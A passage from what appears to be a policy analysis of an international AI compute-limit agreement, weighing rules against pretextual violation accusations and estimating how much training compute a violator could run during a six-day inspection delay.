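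The most useful rule against a pretext may be one that makes the accuser keep to the agreement's limits until inspectors report or a fixed period, such as 30 days, runs out. This would delay the exit that a dishonest accuser wants. The accused would shut down the disputed cluster during that time. To discourage frivolous complaints, the accuser could also have to shut down an equal number of its own chips. But this would burden honest accusers too, and a poor country with few chips might not be able to do it.

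The danger of waiting depends on the size of the violation. In the six days the draft allows for an explanation and then access, 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the limit, while 1,000 could perform only a fifth of the limit. Even the larger run would use less computation than DeepSeek-V3, so its completion would probably not be catastrophic unless training methods had improved a great deal. A violator with 100,000 chips, or one that had already been training for months before anyone complained, could do much more in those six days.
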